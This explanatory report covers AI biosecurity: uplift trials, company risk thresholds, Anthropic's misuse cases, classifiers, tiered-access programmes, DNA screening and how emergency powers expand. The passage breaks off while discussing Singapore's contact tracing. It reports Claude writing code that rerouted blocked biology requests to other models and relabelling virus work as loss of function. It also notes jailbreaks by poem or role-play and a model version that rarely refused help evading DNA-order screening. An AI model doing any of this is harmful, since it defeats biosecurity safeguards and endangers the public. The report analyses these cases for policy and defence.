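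The trial's result also cannot be applied to the models of late 2026. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are now more than a year old. Mistakes with genetic sequences were one of the main obstacles in the trial. Newer systems make fewer of them, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But a model that scores twice as well on an exam may not improve its user's manual skills, so it would be just as wrong to assume that uplift has grown in line with test scores. Only a new trial with current models could show how much uplift has changed.

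### How Anthropic and OpenAI classify their models

AI companies can't wait for such a trial before each release, so they compare each new model with thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI each use two thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns help for people with little training, and the higher one dangers that even experts would struggle to create.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Recent classification |
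|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026: CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High: could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Critical: could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026: High |

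Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2025 wording for High. The definition of Critical comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings for GPT-6.2.

A company can treat a model as having reached the lower threshold without anyone having measured uplift. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat" the new product as High. That same month, novices in the Cambridge trial were using o3, a model from the same family, with little success. OpenAI's decision was still defensible, because the company lacked the strong evidence it would have needed to rule out severe harm. But journalists would be wrong to report the label as proof that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a bioterrorist.

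The higher threshold now matters more, and companies find it harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same decision about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how a developer makes such a judgement. One test for the lower threshold has 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. OpenAI set the pass mark at 36.4%, the score of a biologist who did better than 80% of the 12 PhD-level experts tested, and Astra scored 48.4%. For the higher threshold, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts experimental results it has not seen. Astra fell short on all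 four, scoring 0.53 on one with a pass mark of 0.60 and 0.45 on another with a pass mark of 0.75.

Those thresholds are partly guesses. OpenAI calls three of the four difficult to set, and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. With a threshold of 0.50 instead of 0.60, Astra would have passed the first of the two tests above. Tests can also be flawed. OpenAI retired an older one partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had exactly one right answer.

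OpenAI has since added exploratory tests closer to a working scientist's job. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21, a small improvement between models could easily be luck.

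Tests that need human experts play a large part in assessing models against CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, the newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. A company can rerun an automated test on every new version, but a fast release schedule may not leave time for expert trials.

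Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. The non-profit SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct increase in biological capability. But with the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected without this change, but by one layer of safeguards instead of two.

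### Five biology cases

Tests and trials can't show whether anyone wants to use a model for dangerous work. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse offers some evidence on this from five cases involving working scientists. Anthropic withheld the scientists' institutions and countries.

| | Who used Claude | What safeguard acted | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A covert platform for dozens of life scientists, some with military ties; one request concerned making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | A biology classifier blocked the request; investigators then banned the accounts | The platform returned within days and sent sensitive requests to other companies' models |
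| 2 | A researcher planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to weak ones | Claude's help was mostly clerical, but the laboratory programme appeared to be real |
| 3 | A reseller's customer applying for a grant to study the virus family that includes smallpox | The biology classifier did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
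| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme studying venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A ban for using Claude from an unsupported region; the biology classifier mostly did not act | The same work could lead to painkillers or to paralysing agents |
| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | The same kind of ban; the biology classifier mostly did not act | The researcher wanted progress reports to keep the toxins' identities vague |

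In the first case, the classifier worked, but the research continued. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted sensitive requests to other models, because the developer presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later edited the project's research documents, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Blocking a request at one company therefore does limited good if another company will answer it, or if the user can make the same work sound more innocent.

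The second case is more encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude models that couldn't do expert-level biology. The safeguards didn't stop the research, but they probably made Claude much less useful for it.

Anthropic banned the researchers in the last two cases because of where they were, not what they asked. The regional ban happened to catch work that the biology classifier had let through, but it would not have applied to a scientist making the same requests from a supported country.

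Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable potential for harm, but most were ordinary civilian science, so an agency that treated every biologist at such an institution as a threat would usually be wrong. This search is more informative than the five cases because it covered a whole group of users over a fixed period instead of chosen examples. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 35 efforts were worrying, and the search could include only users whose institutions the company had identified.

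### What classifiers can and cannot separate

Biological knowledge is often dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The grant application in the third case was for research to identify genes that a virus uses to disable its host's defences. Removing such a gene can weaken the virus, which might help someone develop a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone else preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. Two scientists with these different aims could send Claude almost identical requests.

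Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably identify what the user intends. The company therefore wants access to depend partly on who the user is.

This evidence calls for caution. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells access to its strongest models through programmes for vetted users. Some outside experts saw the findings before publication, but reviewing a finished report is a much weaker check than reading the records behind it. One of these experts, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, said that the findings supported concerns about covert use of advanced AI by bad actors, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

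The choice of cases means we can't tell how often classifiers fail on dual-use work. This is less of a problem for the claim that classifiers must sometimes fail, because a few clear examples, such as the grant application, are enough to support it. But Anthropic goes too far in saying that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. Its classifier was designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so its failure to stop experts working on new compounds is weak evidence of what a different classifier could do.

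Classifiers and trained refusals can also do fairly well when requests are clear-cut. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of benign prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. The test also includes dual-use prompts, and requests of this kind are mostly where the difficulty lies. A company can block them too, but it will then turn away honest scientists. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

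The second limit is that Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so none of the five cases is confirmed misuse, although the report's title describes them as misuse. An agency should record them as concerning use, in a separate column from attempted attacks. Otherwise, a later reader could count them as five foiled bioweapon attacks.

The uncertainty about intent strengthens Anthropic's point about classifiers. Its investigators could read thousands of messages and look into users' institutions, and they still could not tell what the research was for. A classifier that sees one request has much less information. Even asking the scientists might not help, because most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat weapons programme believed that their work was basic science or defence.

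But the same uncertainty weakens the cases as evidence of danger. All five projects may have been the vaccine, drug or surveillance research they appeared to be, in which case the safeguards only hindered useful science. The stated aims of the third and fourth projects were beneficial, and Anthropic offers no evidence that those aims were false.

Most of the users hid who or where they were, but that is weak evidence about the purpose of their biology work, because anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude at all. The request in the fifth case to keep the toxins' identities vague is a stronger warning sign, because it had nothing to do with getting around a regional block. It could still have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished results from rivals.

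## Restricting access to high-risk capabilities

Under tiered access, also called managed or trusted access, a developer gives fuller use of a tool only to people who pass stricter checks. The reasoning is that a classifier can't determine a biologist's intent, but requests are easier to classify when the developer already knows who the biologist is and what the project is about. To set up such a scheme, the developer rates the tool, chooses the form of access, sets criteria for users, verifies them, monitors what they do, hears appeals and revises the rules.

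The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has published guidance on most of these steps. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins. The framework draws on interviews and a workshop with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, so it reflects informed opinion, and only experience can show how much misuse it prevents.

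### Rating the tool

The framework has four risk levels. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules belongs at level 1, the lowest. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do, belongs at level 4. The level 4 model could help someone choose changes that make a pathogen more dangerous.

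The developer places a tool between these ends by asking how it could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello list scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The rating can then rise if the model was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

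The framework has no numerical cut-offs, so two careful developers could assign the same model to different levels. NTI next plans to define the tiers more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate them, according to biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif. Until then, developers should at least write down the reasons for a rating so that others can check them.

Ratings can also go out of date. The framework's example for level 2 is a large model trained on protein or genetic sequences from across the living world. It works on many organisms, which raises its risk, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory. If another team later does, the model may need a higher rating, and by then copies may be widespread. A developer unsure between two levels therefore has good reason to start with the stricter one.

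### Choosing between an API and the full model

The next decision is whether users can download the model or only use it through an API.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
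| 4: high | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, the terms for an API are one step less strict than those for the full model. With an API, the developer can count a user's requests, refuse some of them and cut the user off. Someone who has the code and weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer can't get it back. Publishing the code and training data without the weights restricts access only partially, because a technically competent team that could afford the computing could train an equivalent model.

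An API can also widen access, because a laboratory without powerful computers or specialist programmers may be unable to run a model that it is free to download. Google DeepMind offers both forms of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, and users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can also get the weights.

Scientists sometimes need the full model to check published results or build on it, and most journals and many funders expect authors to share their tools openly. The framework therefore allows full access even at level 4, under a licence that forbids further sharing. That seems too generous, because someone planning an attack won't worry about breaking a licence, and one leaked copy is enough to defeat the restriction. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting users work with the weights on protected computers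 that prevent downloading, which would be a better default at level 4.

### Checking who is asking

The framework's terms for users correspond to increasingly demanding checks:

- For an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer checks an email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools.
- For a user with a reason to use the tool, the developer also checks a government ID or speaks to the person by phone or video, and looks for a connection to the scientific community, such as publications.
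- For a user with a specific project, the developer also asks for evidence such as grant documents, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

These checks establish who someone is and where they work, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. The working scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases might have passed some of these checks. But verification makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user would need another identity and perhaps another employer to return, while an anonymous user can open a new account within minutes.

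Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and five are malicious. The check stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious applicants | Legitimate applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 5 | 9,995 |
| Refused | 4 | about 500 |
| Admitted | 1 | about 9,495 |

The developer refuses about 125 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. Fewer than 1% of the applicants it refuses are malicious, so a refusal is almost no evidence that an applicant is malicious. A developer that shared its list of refused applicants with employers or the police would mostly cast suspicion on honest people.

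Whether 125 is too many depends on the tool and on what the refused users lose. If they can still use a slightly weaker version, their loss seems small compared with protection against a deadly pathogen, but it would be large for a tool that could at worst help someone write spam. Wrongful refusals also rise quickly as the check tightens. If a stricter version stopped all five malicious applicants but wrongly refused 20% of the others, the developer would turn away about 1,500 more legitimate users to stop one more malicious one.

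A developer rarely learns which applicants were malicious, so it can't measure the 80%. It can estimate the 5% by giving a random sample of refused applicants a much more thorough second review.

### Monitoring, appeals and revision

The malicious applicant who got through is now one of about 9,500 approved users. Monitoring is more likely to catch them here than on an ordinary service, because users with a specific project have described it. If someone approved for work on wheat disease starts asking about human viruses, a reviewer has a clear reason to get in touch. Carter and Butchello suggest rechecking unusually heavy users and screening requests for signs of high-risk pathogens, though they consider many of these methods underdeveloped.

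Appeals give some wrongly refused users access. If 300 of the 500 in the example appeal and a second reviewer corrects 80% of those mistakes, the number of wrongly refused users falls from 500 to 260. The four malicious applicants can appeal too, and if one succeeds, the number admitted doubles from one to two. The second reviewer should therefore ask for new evidence, such as a call to the applicant's institution, and should not be the person who made the first decision. Applicants also need to know roughly why they were refused so that they can supply the right evidence.

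Revision matters because first versions are often too strict. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which had been passing many questions to a less capable model. In the company's testing, the update cut these interventions by about 85%, so most of the earlier ones had involved questions that Anthropic later decided Fable could answer. Some were everyday questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. If strict rules drive users to a provider with weaker ones, the strict provider loses their business and the chance to monitor them.

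### Programmes in operation

OpenAI and Anthropic now run several tiered-access programmes for their own models, in biology and in cybersecurity.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and the Research tier supports more advanced biology. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users despite the higher risk, but Research organisations have to pass an additional review. OpenAI seems to be relying on vetting in place of some monitoring, which spares trusted scientists false alarms but offers less protection against a malicious employee at an approved organisation.

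A related programme gives free access to people building defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from developers of tools for purposes such as early outbreak detection, and offers GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government bodies. Institutions that want fewer refusals from OpenAI's other models can request access through the separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks those associated with weapons.

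OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces refusals for security work. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks to test a system. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they must pass a government ID check and protect their account with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to use a verified account.

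Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the company's strongest model, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly across science as a whole. The reduction is probably greater for people who work mostly in the restricted areas.

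Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and covers up to 75 people in each. Specialized Access, for work such as testing power grids and interbank payment systems, covers up to 25. Limiting the number of people is useful because an approved organisation may still have untrustworthy staff.

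| Programme | Who can qualify | Who decides | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement; laboratories at US universities | OpenAI | Follow the decision notice or ask Support; apply again |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools worldwide; selected government bodies | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Life-science special access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | OpenAI | Not stated |
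| Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Blue: adults, organisations and governments; Red: organisations | OpenAI | Try verification again if offered; Support can't override the result |
| Cyber Verification Program | Lowest tier: individuals and organisations; higher tiers: organisations | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Apply again after seven days |
| Life Sciences Verification Program, including Mythos | Vetted life-science researchers | Anthropic | Not stated |

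Reapplying is a weak substitute for an appeal, because the same company often judges the new application under the same rules. In an appeal, someone else reviews whether the first decision was wrong. OpenAI tells people who fail Daybreak's verification that Support can't give details of the checks behind the result. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full explanation would help impostors pass. But a company could still say whether the problem was the identity document, the account or the proposed work.

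The lack of an appeal matters most when the company makes the mistake. OpenAI says a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports failing OpenAI's check even though the identity verification had succeeded. Anthropic's cyber programme had accepted the same person at once. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but companies could show this by publishing how often they reverse their access decisions.

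Anthropic's procedure has some useful features. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has been delaying the latter decisions. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits for a decision, which reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, staff can also open a person's identity records to review an appeal. But the company can narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

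### When the capability is already public

None of these programmes can stop someone who runs a different model on their own computer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that this makes it impractical to keep AI from sophisticated attackers. With an open-weight model, the user can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. People have already published versions of popular models retrained in this way. The best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have typically been six months to a year behind the best American ones, though some recent models are competitive on certain tasks.

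A temporary restriction can still be useful. If open models match each new closed model after nine months, a company that restricts every new model keeps attackers nine months behind for as long as that gap lasts. But attackers still get each dangerous capability eventually, so the delay is valuable mainly if someone uses it to prepare, for example by developing a vaccine. A scheme's budget should therefore cover those preparations as well as vetting.

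Restrictions may last longer for specialised biological tools because, as Yassif points out, most of the data needed to train future ones don't yet exist. Trying to remove existing disease data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health, but laboratories can control access to large new datasets from the start. An attacker with an open general-purpose model would then lack the data to build an equivalent tool. This approach depends on deciding which data are dangerous, and experts haven't agreed whether to control only data on human pathogens or a broader range.

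Rescorla also doubts that safeguards on hosted models can hold back sophisticated users. People have got past them by rewriting a forbidden request as a poem or by asking the model to play a role. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. But Rescorla calls the safeguards modestly effective, and many would-be attackers are not sophisticated. Someone who understands viruses may know little about defeating a model's safeguards, and people who can defeat safeguards are even more likely to know little about viruses. Verification adds a risk for people who have both skills, because a failed attempt is linked to their name.

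### Screening DNA orders

Rescorla concludes that defence against biological and chemical weapons will largely have to take place in the physical world. One such defence is screening DNA orders. A person with a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from companies that make it. Screening those orders adds a second check that can stop people whichever AI model they used.

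The supplier checks the customer and compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence is harmless, good practice resembles the NTI framework's level 2 check of the customer's affiliation. If there is a match, suppliers often ask for documents from the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello note that these checks go further than even the framework's level 4, which makes sense because the customer will receive physical material.

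AI can weaken screening that compares sequences with known dangerous ones. A design tool can rewrite a dangerous sequence so that it looks less like the original, while the resulting protein may keep a similar shape. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science tested how well screening detects such sequences, then put some of the study's data and tools under tiered access because they could help someone evade screening. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers in OpenAI's biodefence programme, is working on screening that considers what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. NTI has a standard for attaching information about a new sequence's intended function to AI-generated designs.

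If each gate stopped 80% of attackers and the two gates failed independently, one attacker in 25 would get through both. More would get through in practice, because both gates check institutional affiliation. Someone with a laboratory job could pass both customer checks, leaving sequence comparison as the main independent protection. DNA screening also does nothing against chemical weapons, which don't require DNA.

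Screening is only as strong as the least careful supplier an attacker can reach, because a customer refused by one company can try another, perhaps abroad. Companies that screen carefully also bear costs that their competitors may avoid. Anyone who relies on screening needs to know which suppliers are legally required to do it, whether they must screen customers as well as sequences, and who checks that they comply.

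### Researchers whom the checks exclude

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer and poorer organisations, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. An excellent scientist there may have a personal email address, few publications and no well-known grant.

An average error rate can hide differences between groups of applicants. In the earlier example, suppose that 2,000 of the legitimate applicants come from poorer countries, and that the check wrongly refuses 15% of them but only 2.5% of the other 7,995. The overall error rate is still 5%, but applicants from poorer countries receive about 300 of the 500 mistaken refusals, even though they are only a fifth of the legitimate applicants. Some of the people refused may work where the next outbreak begins.

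Some rules exclude people by location before anyone examines their work. GPT-Rosalind was first available only to Enterprise customers in the United States, according to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*, and its academic plan is still limited to US universities. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Rosalind Biodefense is more open. It is free and accepts qualified applicants from anywhere. It also supports the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines against diseases such as Ebola. But the programme is for defensive projects, so it doesn't help a scientist in Nairobi who wants to use the model for ordinary research.

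An API solves part of the problem because users don't need their own computers to run the model, and free or cheap access helps too. One of NTI's interviewees also wanted a person to judge the evidence because automated checks may not recognise an unfamiliar institution. A developer could accept a recommendation from a research network or funder that already knows the applicant. This favours people with good connections, so developers should publish refusal and reversal rates by country. If applicants from one country failed far more often but won most of their appeals, the check would probably be at fault.

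Collecting more information about applicants can put them at risk. An interviewee told NTI that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others may distrust a platform run by the US government. A scheme should therefore collect no more information than the risk level requires and keep identity records separate from records of what people ask the model.

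### Who writes the rules

In most of these programmes, the company that sells access also decides who qualifies for it. The company therefore has an incentive to admit large customers and to describe limits set for commercial reasons as safety measures. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a small laboratory was refused because it was risky or because it was unprofitable.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that in May OpenAI offered its biology model to federal agencies on terms it had set itself. President Trump had already postponed an executive order that would have set up government review of the most powerful models before release. In September, OpenAI and other companies accepted voluntary commitments on audits, but those commitments give scientists who are refused access nowhere to complain.

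Companies can argue that they know their models best and can change a rule within days. That is a good reason to let them handle individual applications, but a weaker reason to let them choose the criteria in private, withhold error rates and judge complaints about their own decisions. A legislature could require published criteria, reasons for each refusal, independent appeals and yearly statistics without having officials vet every biologist who applies.

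Direct government control can also go badly wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department then authorised release to specific trusted partners and lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Anthropic order restricted access by nationality instead of assessed risk, so for almost three weeks a vaccine researcher in Canada faced the same licence requirement as a weapons scientist in a hostile state.

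## How emergency powers become broader than the threat

The US government lifted its licence requirement for Anthropic's models after less than three weeks. Emergency powers often last far longer, and some spread to matters unrelated to the original threat. Governments have rarely used them against AI misuse, so most of the evidence comes from pandemics, wars and elections.

### How a power outgrows its reason

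Some powers are too broad from the start because the law is vague about when officials may use them. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a "similar national emergency". President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on 3 December 2024 during a dispute with an opposition that controlled parliament. An order banned political activity, and the army had instructions to seize the buildings of the National Assembly and the election commission, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. Soldiers and officials could cite the vague clause as legal authority that night, but lawmakers got into the chamber and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

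A precise trigger does little to limit emergency powers if the law defines the harm too broadly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Laos banned information that "can cause misunderstanding, panic and create negative impact on society". An accurate report about a full hospital could break that rule. Zimbabwe criminalized false reporting about the pandemic and used the law against journalists and critics. Both examples come from *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), a study by V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy.

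Renewal can also become a habit, since every rule that depends on an emergency gives a government another reason to extend it, whether or not the threat remains. Hungary declared a "state of danger" over the war in Ukraine in 2022 and kept extending it. The last extension, for six months, passed in October 2025 by 127 votes to 56, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025). XpatLoop's *Extension of Wartime State of Emergency in Hungary Requested by Magyar* (2026) reports that the following April, Péter Magyar asked for more time even though he had just defeated the government that declared the emergency. He counted at least 160 legal provisions that worked only while it lasted.

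The state of danger ended on 13 May 2026, and the new government did not renew it, EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reports. But parliament had just passed a law to keep many of the decrees. XpatLoop's *War-Related State of Emergency Lifted in Hungary* (2026) lists among them caps on fuel prices and shop markups, and a payment moratorium for farmers hit by frost or swine fever. Frost has nothing to do with the war, though fuel prices have some connection to it. Moving such rules into ordinary law was still an improvement, because parliament could vote on them and several now have end dates.

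Hungary's separate migration emergency dates from 2016. The new government has extended it to 31 December 2026, although the conditions that could justify it are absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). So even a change of government may not end an emergency. *Permanent Emergency*, which compares France and Israel, likewise concludes that declaring an emergency is easy and that the hard part is designing something that forces it to end.

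Officials are also more likely to be blamed for doing too little than for doing too much. If people die because officials did too little, the victims can be identified and journalists can find the warning that was ignored. The harm from doing too much is spread over many people, most of whom never learn why a post disappeared or an application failed. OpenAI faced lawsuits and threats of legislation for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the police, so the next executive with a borderline case will know that failing to report can lead to a lawsuit. Yoon did face consequences for overreach, but his was unusually visible because it involved soldiers on live television.

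### Comparisons across many countries

At least 125 national governments declared a state of emergency on health grounds during the pandemic, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) separate how hard it is for a government to declare an emergency from what it gains by doing so. The difficulty depends on who can declare one, who has to agree and which events qualify. The gains are powers such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. Governments declare emergencies more often where it is easier to do so.

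Greater emergency powers don't seem to save lives. In data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected, national income and the form of government. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. If the powers themselves caused deaths, the link would probably be stronger in countries that had declared an emergency, but it was not clearly different there. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may be worse at rescuing people for other reasons. The data are therefore better evidence against the claim that broad powers are necessary than for the claim that they cause deaths.

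Governments also break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and found that 115 of them, about one in seven, were unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. That is a little surprising, since a longer list should make it easier to stay within the law.

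They also found, oddly, that declarations were more often unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. An extra check gives a government one more rule to break, and a country with almost no rules could have no unlawful declarations, so this result doesn't mean that the check is harmful.

V-Dem's researchers examined governments' conduct in 144 countries during the pandemic for seven kinds of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend (such as freedom from torture), abusive enforcement, measures without a time limit, excessive limits on parliament, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. A lockdown or a postponed election did not count as a violation by itself. They combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1 and sorted countries by severity.

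| Violations | Countries, March–June 2020 | Countries, April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

CNN's *European leaders seized more power during the pandemic* (May 2021) reported fears that politicians would not give their new powers back. The table suggests that many had already given them back. The number of countries with no violations or only minor ones rose from 48 to 83 in a year, and the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Courts restrained emergency powers in some places. Lesotho's High Court ruled the suspension of parliament illegal within weeks, and Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. But in El Salvador the president defied three rulings, and the judges later lost their posts.

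The figures showing this improvement stop in June 2021, and Kolvani and colleagues note that many countries still had measures with no end date. *The Pandemic's Comparative Impact on Constitutional Checks and Balances within the EU* (Kettemann and Böck, 2023) collects later reports on individual countries, which are mostly reassuring about formal powers. Italy's parliament went back to its normal procedures, and the British chapter reports no big constitutional change. Greece was less encouraging. Its government had paid news media about €20 million for a pandemic campaign, with less than 1% going to outlets that supported the opposition. In April 2023, weeks before an election, it gave the media another €9 million, citing the war in Ukraine.

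Governments that committed more violations of democratic standards did not report fewer deaths from COVID-19, according to *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021). This is evidence against the excuse that beating journalists or sidelining parliament was necessary to save lives. It is not evidence against lockdowns, because the paper's index doesn't count ordinary lockdowns as violations. A government that censors the press can also hide deaths, so the worst violators may have had more deaths than they reported.

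In its study, the Israel Democracy Institute found that emergencies sped up democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. But the institute chose those five countries because their democracies had declined, so they can show how an emergency damages a democracy but not how often this happens. The institute also notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

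### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Once a state has collected data for one purpose, it can use the data for another with almost no extra effort. Singapore launched TraceTogether, which did not use AI, in March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading and there was no vaccine. The app, and later a small token that people could carry instead, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices so that health officials could find an infected person's contacts.

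From at least mid-2020, ministers gave blanket assurances that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to a speech by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). Mothership (2021) reported that 78% of residents were taking part by January 2021.

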